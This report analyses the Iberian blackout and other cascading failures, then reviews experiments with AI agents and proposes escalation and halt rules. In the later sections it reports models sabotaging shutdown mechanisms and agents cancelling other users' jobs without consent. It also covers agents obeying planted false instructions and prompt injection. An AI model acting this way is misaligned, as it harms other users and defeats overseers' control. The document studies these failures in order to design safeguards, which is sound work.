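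The blackout was the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage. Balkan Green Energy News reports that another ENTSO-E panel has since attributed a blackout in North Macedonia to the same cause.

Power plants disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high, to protect their equipment. This can raise the voltage for everyone else through its effect on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Engineers measure reactive power in megavars.

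Many Spanish wind and solar plants were absorbing reactive power that day, which held the voltage down. When one disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose at neighboring plants and brought them closer to disconnecting too.

Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, and ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of briefing slides, give the sequence:

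| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts |
| 12:32:57 | Plants near Granada producing 355 megawatts disconnect |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid |
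| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The reduction in output mattered because these plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to the power they produced, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha calculate that the 500-megawatt reduction removed about 100 megavars of absorption when the voltage was already high. The Granada disconnection removed another 165 megavars.

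The main grid near Granada was at 417.9 kilovolts when those plants disconnected, well below Spain's upper limit of 435. But the protective device measured the voltage on the other side of a transformer, where it was higher relative to its normal level. Operators often have no measurements from such places.

According to Meyer-Tien in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kilovolts, so the grid could be within its normal range but still close to the disconnection point. pv magazine also reports that many renewable plants disconnected before the voltage at their grid connection reached the required threshold.

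Operators had contributed to the high voltage earlier that morning, when they followed an agreed protocol to calm oscillations in power and voltage. The protocol worked, but it left some lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Operators also had shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, but had to connect them manually. About 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

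When plants disconnect, the grid's frequency falls, and a second automatic protection, load shedding, cuts off some customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. ENTSO-E found that load shedding activated in both countries but could not stop a blackout caused by high voltage. Cutting off customers can raise the voltage further because it reduces the load on the lines.

According to a section of the final report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), Spain's voltage was more than 10% above its reference level for 16 seconds. This rise helped bring down the grid, but it did not qualify as a voltage violation on the European incident scale, which counts one only after 30 seconds.

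### Simulating the grid without its protection

Albustami and Taha tested how much of such a cascade comes from the protection itself. They simulated four grids with light loads and renewable plants close to their voltage limits. In the smallest grid, no plant disconnected. In each of the others, they took the event with the largest predicted cascade and repeated it with different rules:

| Grid model | Plants that disconnected | Plants over the limit with protection off | Plants that disconnected when each kept absorbing reactive power afterward |
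|---|---|---|---|
| 39-bus test grid | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Northeastern North America | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Great Britain | 17 | 1 | 2 |

In the British model, protective systems disconnected 17 plants, but only one would have faced excessive voltage if all 17 had stayed connected. The cascade nearly disappears when a disconnecting plant's absorption stays in place (last column), which indicates that the loss of absorption caused it. These models don't include expectations or panic, so they are good evidence that protection alone can amplify a fault.

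Turning off the protection would still be a poor solution, because it is meant to prevent damage to equipment. In a separate simulated grid that Albustami and Taha adjusted to resemble Iberia, the affected area split from its neighbors four seconds after the first plant disconnected. Without the plants' overvoltage protection, the area split off much later and kept running afterward. When the plants instead adjusted their reactive power in response to the voltage, none disconnected and the area never split off. The model only approximates Iberia, and its voltage rose more slowly than the real grid's did.

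### Who was responsible

ENTSO-E's panel said that its report does not assign liability, but others have assigned blame. An official Spanish investigation blamed both errors at conventional power plants and "bad planning" by the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. A report commissioned by the electricity companies' association mainly blames Red Eléctrica, according to Strategic Energy. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research center UKERC, cites Red Eléctrica's own report for the claim that some conventional plants failed to provide the voltage control they had been engaged to provide. The companies and the operator each have an interest in blaming the other.

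Morão (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, says the root cause was regulation that kept renewable plants from using their ability to control voltage. According to UKERC, Red Eléctrica had identified this gap and was waiting for approval to change the rules.

The existing rules for conventional plants were also badly suited to an emergency. They counted a plant as providing the service if at least 9 of 12 samples in an hour, one every five minutes, met the requirement. They did not specify how quickly plants had to respond. The cascade took 24 seconds from the Granada disconnection to the loss of the lines to France and Morocco. The panel found that several plants had met their targets in fewer than 75% of samples that morning, but did not determine whether they had broken the rules.

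Investigators can establish the order of the disconnections from recordings, though Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the panel struggled to get good data from several Spanish companies. Claims about what would have prevented the blackout are less certain because they depend on models. The panel concluded that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe even with much more inertia, the resistance to frequency changes that heavy spinning generators provide. According to The Sun's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*, ENTSO-E's chair told Reuters that doubling the connections to other countries would not have prevented the blackout, but the panel had not yet finished analyzing the causes.

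Albustami and Taha note that the voltage at Granada rose by 16 to 17 kilovolts in about a minute, but the panel's static models reproduce only 3 to 4 kilovolts of that rise. The panel's finding that voltage control was ineffective does not depend on explaining the whole rise, but a claim that a particular amount of extra control would have been enough would need a better model.

### How operators restored service

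Operators recovered from these failures by making repairs manually, limiting the work coming in, switching off a harmful response and restarting in stages:

| Failure | What operators did | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| AWS's empty DNS record | Repaired it manually | 2 hours 37 minutes from the failure |
| AWS's expired leases | Limited incoming work and restarted selected machines | 1 hour 49 minutes to begin, then 1 hour 14 minutes to restore the leases |
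| AWS's false health-check failures | Switched off automatic failover | 2 hours 44 minutes from detection to the switch-off |
| Iberian blackout | Restarted separate parts of the grid, then joined them | About 12 hours in Portugal and 15½ in Spain |

AWS had no recovery procedure for the leases, and engineers tried several other measures before finding a remedy. Finding it took longer than carrying it out. After the outage, AWS switched off its DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault, which was possible because the servers could work for a while without the automation. In Iberia, the cascade was over before anyone could have made such a decision.

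Limiting demand helped AWS because its systems had more work than they could handle. On the Iberian grid, automatic load shedding corrected for a shortage of generation but not for the high voltage. Reducing demand can therefore help or do nothing, depending on what has gone wrong.

Both recoveries were gradual. AWS began relaxing its limits on requests at 11:23 a.m. and finished at 1:50 p.m. In Spain, PAC World records that operators restored links to Morocco at 1:04 p.m. and to France at 1:35 p.m., which gave them outside power. Operators also used plants that can start without outside power to create small working sections of the grid. Power Peak Digest counts eight of these sections by 3:30 p.m., after some failed first attempts.

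These restarts succeeded because the servers, power plants and power lines still functioned. When Terra's validators restarted their blockchain in May 2022, its software also ran again, but the buyers who had given LUNA its value did not come back.

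## Experiments and incidents with AI agents

AWS's health checks could not tell why a server had failed a test. An AI agent could read the logs, work out that the server was only waiting for its network settings, and leave it in service. It could also misread the logs and remove more servers. In experiments published in 2026, some agents caught their own mistakes, while others noticed a problem and did nothing.

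### Where AI agents already act

Programs already make small payments without a person approving each one. With a protocol called x402, a website can respond to a request with a demand for payment, and the requesting program pays and resends the request. In *Stablecoins as the Monetary Substrate for AI Agents*, Airre and Lijour cite the network's own figures of more than 35 million transactions worth about $10 million by January 2026, an average of roughly 29 cents each. The figures don't show how many of the payers were AI agents.

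Agents also write a lot of software. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites a projection that Claude Code, an AI programming agent, will write over 20% of public code changes on GitHub by the end of the year. This projection doesn't measure how often agents have permission to deploy changes during an outage.

Ant Group's AI assistant recommends investments to tens of millions of people, according to *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026), but customers make the decisions. Trading agents could act on their own. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) rates academic designs for such agents, none of which includes the controls that the paper tests and that market rules require. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, notes a lack of studies on the combined effect of many such agents on a market.

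Yazdinejad and colleagues propose a way to govern cyber defense systems on power grids, but they do not document a system in operation. None of these examples shows an agent with emergency authority over servers or a power grid.

Agents have already caused harm outside experiments. Paliskara and colleagues cite an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another in which OpenAI's agents took over a public German wiki. The best test of the comparison with stablecoins would be an incident in which an agent made an outage worse while trying to repair it, but neither of these was that kind. The experiments come closer, although they all used simulations or stored data.

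### A loop that rewrites its own instructions

In *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) studied a feedback loop made of AI agents. One agent reads clinical notes and decides whether each patient has a certain symptom. Other agents study its mistakes and rewrite its instructions, and then it tries again. The other agents broaden the instructions if it misses too many cases and narrow them if it raises too many false alarms.

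The loop ran for seven rounds on each of three symptoms. The agents learned from 200 development notes, and the researchers used another 200 validation notes to check whether the improvements carried over to new patients. They also tried two kinds of supervision:

- A steering agent checked the score after each round. If it had not improved, the agent told the others to try a different direction.
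- A selecting agent let all seven rounds finish, then chose the version with the best score on the development notes.

The table gives F1 scores on the validation notes. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a system finds most real cases and raises few false alarms.

| Symptom | Share of notes | First version | Seventh version | Best version with steering | Version selected afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
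| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Without supervision, the seventh version was worse than the first for every symptom. For brain fog, the share of real cases that the system found swung between 0% and 100%. Two of the seven versions found none, yet they still classified at least 95% of notes correctly because so few patients had the symptom, so that percentage alone would not have revealed the problem.

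The agents narrowed the instructions too far, then broadened them too far. These swings resemble those of a stabilizer that corrects too strongly. They happened despite a rollback rule that restored the previous version whenever a new one scored worse on the development notes.

Cagan and colleagues conclude that steering made the failure worse and that selecting a past version prevented it. The results only partly support this, because steering did worse than no supervision only on brain fog. There were about six cases of brain fog (3% of 200 notes), so a single patient changes the share of cases found by about 17 percentage points. On the other two symptoms, the steered version did better than the unsupervised seventh version, though this comparison somewhat favors steering because it compares the best steered version with the last unsupervised one.

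The selecting agent chose the first version every time, so it did no better than stopping after one round. For brain fog, it passed over the second version, which would have scored 0.44. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a summary on the research group's website, says steering intensified the swings, but the paper says it reduced them on the development notes.

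The brain fog result illustrates the danger of adding a second controller that relies on the same unreliable measurements as the first. The steering agent pushed the system further toward whatever scored well on the development notes, raising that score to 0.47 while the score on new patients fell to zero. The selecting agent used the same scores but could only choose among existing versions, which limited the damage it could do.

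Selecting the best version afterward is also harder in an emergency. An agent can try seven sets of instructions on stored notes without harming anyone, but it can safely try seven repairs on a power grid only if it can test them on a copy or undo each one.

In a more successful experiment, reported in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an agent revised the instructions for solving competition mathematics problems. Its additions raised the score on training problems from 60% to 66.7%, but the score on separate problems was 50.2%, slightly below where it had started. The agent recorded that its additions were hurting and began removing them. Its final version scored 52.0% on 150 test problems, while the version with the best earlier validation score got 49.3%. The difference is only about four problems, so the agent's decision to remove its additions is better evidence than the final score.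 An agent can recognize that its corrections are failing if it has a separate measurement to check them against.

*Improving the Improver* (2026) tries to build this into medical agents by borrowing from the PID controller. Before the system adopts a change, it has to consider the current errors, the record of past changes and the likely response.

### Teams that check less

Several agents might share the work of an emergency repair. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, comparing single agents with teams whose members all ran on the same model.

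In one task, the agents wrote a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and sending one home costs $500, and the instructions say that a missed case is fatal. The program is supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it can't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis. The budget covers only 14 treatments, so the program can catch at most half the cases. Catching 95% takes at least 27 treatments, which raises the average cost to $1,445.

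Each team had eight programmers and a project manager that divided up the work. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models.

The second task was to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation. On this task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. An operator therefore can't tell from one task how well a team will handle another.

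Srinivasan and colleagues looked for diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. They had another AI model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished sepsis program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did all three less often than single agents did. Some team members noticed the harm but treated it as outside their assignment.

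The next table shows how much various arrangements improved on an ordinary team, averaged across models. The last column compares runs with the same record of testing, noticing and fixing.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | With equal testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
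| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the single agent's advantage disappears in the last column, which suggests that teams did worse largely because they checked and fixed less. The safety document must have worked some other way, and Srinivasan and colleagues think it made the programmers generally more cautious.

This is good evidence but not proof. The researchers did not randomly assign which runs would include a test, so runs with more checking may have differed in other ways. The AI model that labeled the transcripts was also given each run's final result, although it had to quote evidence for every label. On the news task, the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

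One of the eight programmers was the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. Naming a safety lead helped on most models but gave uneven results on two. Adding a document that set out the safety requirements made the benefit more reliable.

Several similar-sounding measures did not close the gap: telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety, having the agents review one another's work, and requiring programmers to escalate any safety concern to the project manager. An escalation rule can't help if nobody runs the test that would reveal the concern.

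These agents faced no emergency, and the experiment tested only one company's models. But conventional systems can divide responsibility in a similar way, as did the temperature controller and work scheduler that together kept a computer overheating.

### Separate agents for separate users

Agents may also work for different people who need the same resource. Paliskara and colleagues gave each simulated user a separate agent and compared the outcome with that of a single agent serving everyone. The results for the model Claude Opus 5 were as follows:

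| Shared resource | Separate agents that could communicate | One agent for everyone | What helped the separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% of the best possible value | 64% | A lead that ranked jobs by value |
| Queue for releasing software | 81% of the best possible value | 92% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| Appointments at a full clinic | 70.5% of urgent cases handled | 84.3% | Stricter instructions on booking |
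| Group orders and bookings | Honored a user's special request about half as often | About twice as often | Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages |

In the computing budget task, a larger share of agents stayed idle in larger teams. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted in teams of four and 10% in teams of sixteen. A lead improved the outcome at every team size, much as the safety lead had in the sepsis task.

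Appointing a lead agent barely improved group orders. When only the lead could check out, Opus 5 teams honored one user's request in 47.4% of runs that had previously failed, compared with 45.5% when those runs were repeated without a lead. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent had not read it before checking out. Making the agent read its messages first raised the success rate to 73.1%. Like AWS's DNS program, the agent had acted on out-of-date information, and appointing a lead did not fix that.

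But more information did not always help. In the clinic, a patient's details could be spread over several calls. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed to book a patient in time, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. The agent handling the patient often booked a later day because it would not displace a routine appointment. Opus 5 teams that could not send messages did better than teams that could, by 81.0% to 69.5%, though agents without messaging could still read shared patient notes.

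Some agents harmed other users to help their own. In the computing task, agents running on GPT and Qwen models canceled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with interference usually scored higher overall, so an operator who looked only at total output would have rewarded it. During an outage, an agent defending one service could take capacity from another that needed it more.

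### Simulated bank runs

The experiments that most resemble a stablecoin collapse put AI agents in the position of the holders. Fu, Xu and Ren simulated a bank with fifteen depositors, all running on the same model. In each of twelve rounds, every depositor stated how likely it was to withdraw, and the simulation used that probability to decide at random whether the depositor withdrew. The depositors could not communicate and saw the bank's finances one round late.

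The bank paid withdrawals first with cash, then by selling assets early at 85 or 70 cents on the dollar. At 70 cents, paying out $100 used up assets that would later have been worth $143. Every withdrawal therefore weakened the bank for the remaining depositors and gave them more reason to leave.

The researchers tested seven models, with five runs each. The bank would have survived if the depositors had stayed, but it failed in 27 of the 35 runs. They then tried three ways of letting depositors commit to staying:

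| Arrangement | Runs in which the bank survived, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| No agreement | 8 |
| The bank pays depositors who promise to stay | 19 |
| The bank asks for promises without paying | 25 |
| Depositors form their own coalition | 26 |

Paying for promises helped least, partly because the payments added to the bank's debts. Coalition members had to give notice before withdrawing, and that rule itself produced part of the benefit. But depositors outside the coalition also became calmer. Their stated chance of withdrawing stayed near 20%, compared with a climb toward 53% without any agreement. The coalition thus lowered h, the part of the loop gain that measures holders' reaction to bad news. Early promises mattered most. When depositors had committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds, the system survived in 82% of runs, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less.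 Those two figures include runs from a similar simulation in which lenders decided whether to renew a loan.

Results varied widely by model. Without any agreement, DeepSeek's depositors kept the bank open in all five trials, while those of four other models brought it down every time. With one of the GPT models, the bank failed every time even when there was a coalition. The results therefore don't show that AI agents in general cause bank runs, and five trials per model is a small sample.

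The failure rate is also not a forecast for real banks, because Fu, Xu and Ren chose the bank's finances so that the outcome would depend on the depositors. The wording of the instructions may also affect the outcome. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Ruaño and Rajan (2026) begin their instructions for a similar simulation by telling the agent that it is a depositor "during a possible bank run," which could make withdrawal seem sensible.

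### Agents that make the same mistake

If many agents make independent mistakes, the mistakes partly cancel out. If the agents think alike, they don't. Suppose each agent's error has variance σ², a measure of how widely errors spread, and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error of N agents is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The variance specific to each agent shrinks as the number of agents grows, but the variance common to all of them does not. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured both by giving seven models 64 trading scenarios. They calculated the variance in the part of each model's trades that was not explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value. This variance was 0.021 for a single model, of which 0.010 was common to all seven.

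With those figures, ten agents have a combined variance of about 0.011, and a thousand agents still have 0.010. Ten agents with independent errors would have 0.0021. Ten of these agents therefore cancel out one another's errors only about as well as two independent agents would. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites an even stronger case, in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

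More capable models behaved more alike, and two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies. An operator that buys a backup agent from a second supplier may therefore get less independence than it expects. But these results come from only seven models, and each model appears in six of the 21 pairs compared.

Acting alike is harmless or even helpful when the agents are right. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which an asset's true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. AI traders who saw an accurate estimate of the value moved the price toward it, and the price followed the value more closely as they replaced traders who acted at random.

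The researchers then gave every AI trader the same false commentary, saying that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. An estimate of $120 would suggest a true value of only $92 to $96, so if the asset is trading at $100, the agents sell when they should buy. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders. The AI traders had been stabilizing prices but now destabilized them, and adding more agents made this effect stronger.

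The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the test partly measures whether they obey bad instructions. That makes the test a less realistic model of ordinary market news but more relevant to a deliberate attack, in which someone could influence many agents at once by placing text where they will read it.

Small differences between agents can reduce the problem. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents read the same record and chose where to send their requests. Groups running on a model called Sol completed an average of 6.0 of eight jobs. Giving each agent a different number raised the average to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12. The different numbers helped by spreading requests more evenly within each group, although the share going to the most popular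 option was almost the same as with a common number. The method did not work with Haiku, whose agents all made the same choice whatever number they saw.

### The speed of a crisis

In *AI Financial Crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue that AI will make financial crises faster and more severe. In a crisis, a financial institution has to decide whether to stay in the market or run. If it expects others to run, it does best by running first. AI can analyze the situation and act much faster than people, so a crisis that once took days or weeks might take minutes or hours. In February 2025, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk" (quoted in Treasury & Risk, *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets*, 2025).

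The blog Naked Capitalism, in its introduction to Danielsson and Uthemann's column, replied that a crisis of this kind had already happened in 1987, when portfolio insurance programs sold automatically into a falling market. If portfolio insurance was to blame, fast automated crises are not new and do not require advanced AI.

Hansen and Lee (2025) provide some contrary evidence in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. The models relied mainly on their private information and followed the crowd less than people do, although some changes to the experiment could make them herd.

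This is compatible with what Ross and colleagues found. Agents that ignore one another can still act in unison if they reason alike and read the same news. Private information protects against this only if the agents have different information, but agents that monitor a power grid or a cloud service may all depend on the same few sensors.

The claim about speed remains largely untested. In the simulated bank run, for example, a round does not correspond to a set length of time, and nobody tries to intervene. The best evidence comes from simpler programs. Terra's collapse took days, partly because people had to decide to leave. If agents had managed everyone's money, the small depositors might have left Anchor at the same time as the large ones. Depositors would then have shared the losses more fairly, but Terraform would have had less time to respond.

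### How far the comparison with stablecoins holds

Agents can sometimes detect that they are failing, as the mathematics experiment showed, while Terra's program could not. This is the strongest reason to doubt the comparison, but in the other experiments, detecting the failure often wasn't enough. The steering agent in the clinical study saw a lack of progress and then drove the system toward a worse result. Members of the sepsis teams saw that patients would die and left the problem to others. An operator can't assume that an agent will stop a failing repair just because it has the information to do so.

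A second difference is that a run needs many people who are free to leave. An agent that restarts servers does not face investors who might panic, so the death spiral is a poor model for its work. The AWS outage and the Iberian blackout are better models, because automatic protection amplified those failures without any panic. But agents that keep their funds in stablecoins, as Airre and Lijour propose, could take part in a run themselves. Airre and Lijour's model adds a penalty for the risk that agents' tasks using the same coin will all lose money together.

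Terra's code was also public, so traders could work out in advance how it would respond and profit from that. An agent's behavior is harder to predict, so it should be harder to exploit in this way, but an attacker who can influence what the agent reads doesn't need to predict it precisely. Airre and Lijour cite an analysis in which 94.4% of leading agents were vulnerable to prompt injection, where instructions hidden in a document or web page take control of an agent. Attackers can use almost anything an agent reads to mislead it, while they could mislead Terra's program only about prices.

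Agents are also harder to investigate than Terra, whose code was public. Researchers had to use another AI model to judge from transcripts why the agents on the sepsis teams acted as they did.

The stablecoin comparison works best for groups of agents that share a model, a source of information or a limited resource. Terra's redemption rule did little harm until many holders used it at once. One agent that moves traffic away from a slow data center may be acting sensibly. But if a hundred agents read the same alert and move traffic to the same alternative, they can overload that data center, and each will then see a new emergency.

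## Tripwires and escalation rules for AI agents with emergency authority

A tripwire could stop an agent before it overloads the second data center, and an escalation rule could bring in a person who can see what the other agents are doing. Researchers have published many such rules for AI agents, mostly without testing them. The collapses and outages above can substitute for some of the missing tests because investigators have established the order of events.

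### When an agent should ask for help

Suppose an agent has a repair in mind and is right with probability p. Calling an engineer costs c in labor, and a wrong repair costs w. If the agent acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × w, so calling is cheaper whenever p is below

1 − c/w.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves that an agent minimizes expected cost by acting only when the expected cost of a wrong repair is no more than the cost of calling an engineer. If the engineer costs $100 and a wrong repair costs $1,000, the agent should act only when it is at least 90% sure the repair is right. If a wrong repair could bring down a service at a cost of $100,000, it should be at least 99.9% sure.

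An operator can check whether an agent follows the rule by finding the accuracy at which it asks for help half the time. Suppose that point is 70% when it should be 90%. On tasks where the agent is right 80% of the time, it will usually act, at an expected cost of $200, even though asking for help would cost only $100.

This formula assumes that the engineer never makes mistakes. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a junior AI agent can pass a task to a senior one, and should do so when its confidence is below

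q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L.

Here q is the chance that the senior agent is right, L is the loss from an error, and γ is the cost of handing over. The last term is the cost of the steps the junior agent would still need to finish the task, divided by L.

The same arithmetic works for a person. If we leave out the last term and set L to $100,000, γ to $100 and q to 95%, the threshold is 94.9%, lower than before because the engineer might also be wrong. Now suppose the outage costs $2,000 a minute and the engineer takes 20 minutes to respond. Waiting adds $40,000 to γ, and the threshold drops to 54.9%. If the engineer takes more than about 47 minutes, the threshold falls below zero, and the agent should never wait for an answer before acting.

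Both formulas fail if the agent is confident but wrong. A confidence threshold would not have helped Binance in October 2025 if its liquidation engine had treated its own order-book prices as certain.

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) gives a rule that the agent escalates to a person if its confidence is low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a budget. *Think Before You Act* (2026) has a similar list, with forbidden actions in place of costly ones. It also requires the agent to send the person its intended action, the rule that stopped it, and its reasoning.

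Escalation rules can also depend on the results of an agent's actions. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes safeguards for agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. One is a circuit breaker that hands an incident from the agent to a person. It opens when the agent repeatedly fails to repair the same object, when the security rules repeatedly block its actions, or when a change does not improve the signal that prompted it. In the paper's example, an agent keeps restarting a service that is failing because of a broken database elsewhere. The paper reports no measurements of how well the breaker works.

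Nobody has run either rule on data from the earlier episodes, so the following table rests on judgment:

| Episode | Would Roitman's rule have caught it? | Would the circuit breaker have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dai auctions, March 2020 | Yes, but with a call for each of 4,447 auctions | Yes, after the first few bids near zero |
| IRON, June 2021 | Yes, but also every redemption on a quiet day | Yes, in the afternoon, if it had tracked IRON's price |
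| TerraUSD, May 2022 | Yes, but also every redemption on a quiet day | Late, because reserve purchases held the price up until May 9 |
| Dai–USDC swap, March 2023 | Only if the budget counted losses at market prices | Yes, because Dai fell as the swaps continued |
| USDe on Binance, October 2025 | Yes, but with far too many calls in a few minutes | Yes, because each sale lowered the price that triggered the next |
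| AWS failover, October 2025 | Probably not, because removing a server is cheap and reversible | Yes |
| xUSD, November 2025 | No, because the old price made each loan look safe | No, because the program was not attempting a repair |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | No, because the cascade was too fast for a person | No, because each plant disconnected only once |

Roitman's rule applies to actions one at a time, which suits an agent about to delete a database. It would have given people too many actions to review in most of the financial cases, where each action was routine and the damage came from the number of them. The circuit breaker suits a feedback loop better, but it needs a measurement of the outcome, which Terra's program lacked because it never looked up the market price of UST.

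### Six rules compared with the cases

A rate limit should count whatever does the damage. Terra's limit counted dollars, but the number of new tokens ruined LUNA holders. Podala Narasimha proposes limits on an agent's requests, changes, computing and spending, which could repeat the mistake because one request can shut down fifty servers. The proposal partly addresses this by checking what each request contains. One check stops an agent from cutting the number of running copies of a service to zero, but it would allow a cut from a hundred copies to one, though in production a separate rule would send that request to a person. A limit on the share of working capacity that agents have removed would address the danger directly.

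The best evidence for such a limit is MakerDAO's daily cap on swaps between USDC and Dai in March 2023. The cap was too high to prevent a heavy loss of confidence, but Dai stopped falling with USDC once traders reached the cap.

The second rule stops an agent when its action does not improve the signal that prompted it. The operator has to decide how long to give the action to work. AWS needed 74 minutes to restore its server leases after engineers had found the right remedy, so a ten-minute deadline might have interrupted a repair that was working. The rule should also compare the signal with its level at the start of the incident, because an agent can do harm through a series of small steps that each look reasonable. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites a study in which a simple monitor caught 94.7% of such violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance.

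Other people's actions can also make the breaker's readings misleading. From May 7 to 9, 2022, it would have recorded UST holding near a dollar and logged this as the effect of redemptions, when Terraform and its reserve fund were buying UST.

A second sensor helps when the agent's actions distort the first one. USDe was near a dollar on other exchanges while Binance was liquidating customers at 65 cents. AWS could have compared failed health checks with the share of customers' requests that each server was still answering. The two sensors must be independent, unlike the scores that the steering agent shared with the agents it supervised in the clinical-notes experiment.

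Requiring two sensors to agree also makes the agent miss more real emergencies. Suppose each sensor raises a false alarm 5% of the time and misses 5% of real faults, and their errors are independent. If both must agree before the agent acts, false alarms fall to 0.25%, but missed faults rise to 9.75%. The extra missed faults are worth accepting when the action is irreversible, but not when it does little harm and the agent can undo it.

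The fourth rule should let the people in charge tighten a limit immediately but require a separate decision to loosen it, by someone who is not running the repair. People most want to raise a limit when it is holding something back, as with Proposal 1164, which would have quadrupled Terra's redemption limit during the run. MakerDAO moved toward faster tightening after March 2023, when it proposed letting voters close a swap without the usual timelock.

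Loosening limits should not be banned outright, because some limits do harm. China's regulator suspended its stock market circuit breaker after four trading days, and the rule proposed here would have allowed that. But the agent should not be able to change its own limits. Podala Narasimha puts some of the checks in the Kubernetes server that receives every change, so they still apply if an attacker takes over the agent and steals its credentials.

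An agent that stops also needs a safe state to hold while it waits, because stopping can be dangerous. Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can cause a runaway reaction or a toxic release, so trained operators have to shut it down in a set order. For the Spanish power plants that disconnected in April 2025, a better safe state would have been to keep absorbing reactive power. For IRON, it would have been to pay out only the USDC once TITAN was worthless.

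*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six ways to interrupt an agent. A control system can pause the agent, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify its action, defer the action until a condition is met, or roll back what the agent has done. After an escalation, the agent stays suspended until someone answers, and no action goes ahead unless it passes every relevant control. This works well for an agent that makes payments, but suspending an agent that runs a cooling pump could cause an accident.

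The last rule gives a named person the power to halt the agent. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 in which an escalator near Boston trapped a man by his clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the stop button, though anyone could have. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign urging people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped someone else in July, it stopped within about two minutes. Two accidents are weak evidence, but AI teams also caught more sepsis cases when one agent was responsible for safety. Terra's validators had no designated leader for such a decision, and they first stopped the blockchain on the sixth day of the run.

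Halting an agent must not depend on its cooperation. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. In another case, an agent shut itself down and deleted its files when a stranger who had copied the owner's display name told it to. The system therefore has to verify who is giving the order and then cut off the agent from outside. In Podala Narasimha's design, a single rehearsed procedure revokes the agent's credentials, shuts down its program, blocks its network access and ends its open sessions.

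| Rule | Person to call | If nobody answers | Cost of firing wrongly | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit in the unit that does the harm | Engineer on call | The limit stays in force | Some real faults wait for repair | Helped Dai in 2023; Terra's limit used the wrong unit and failed |
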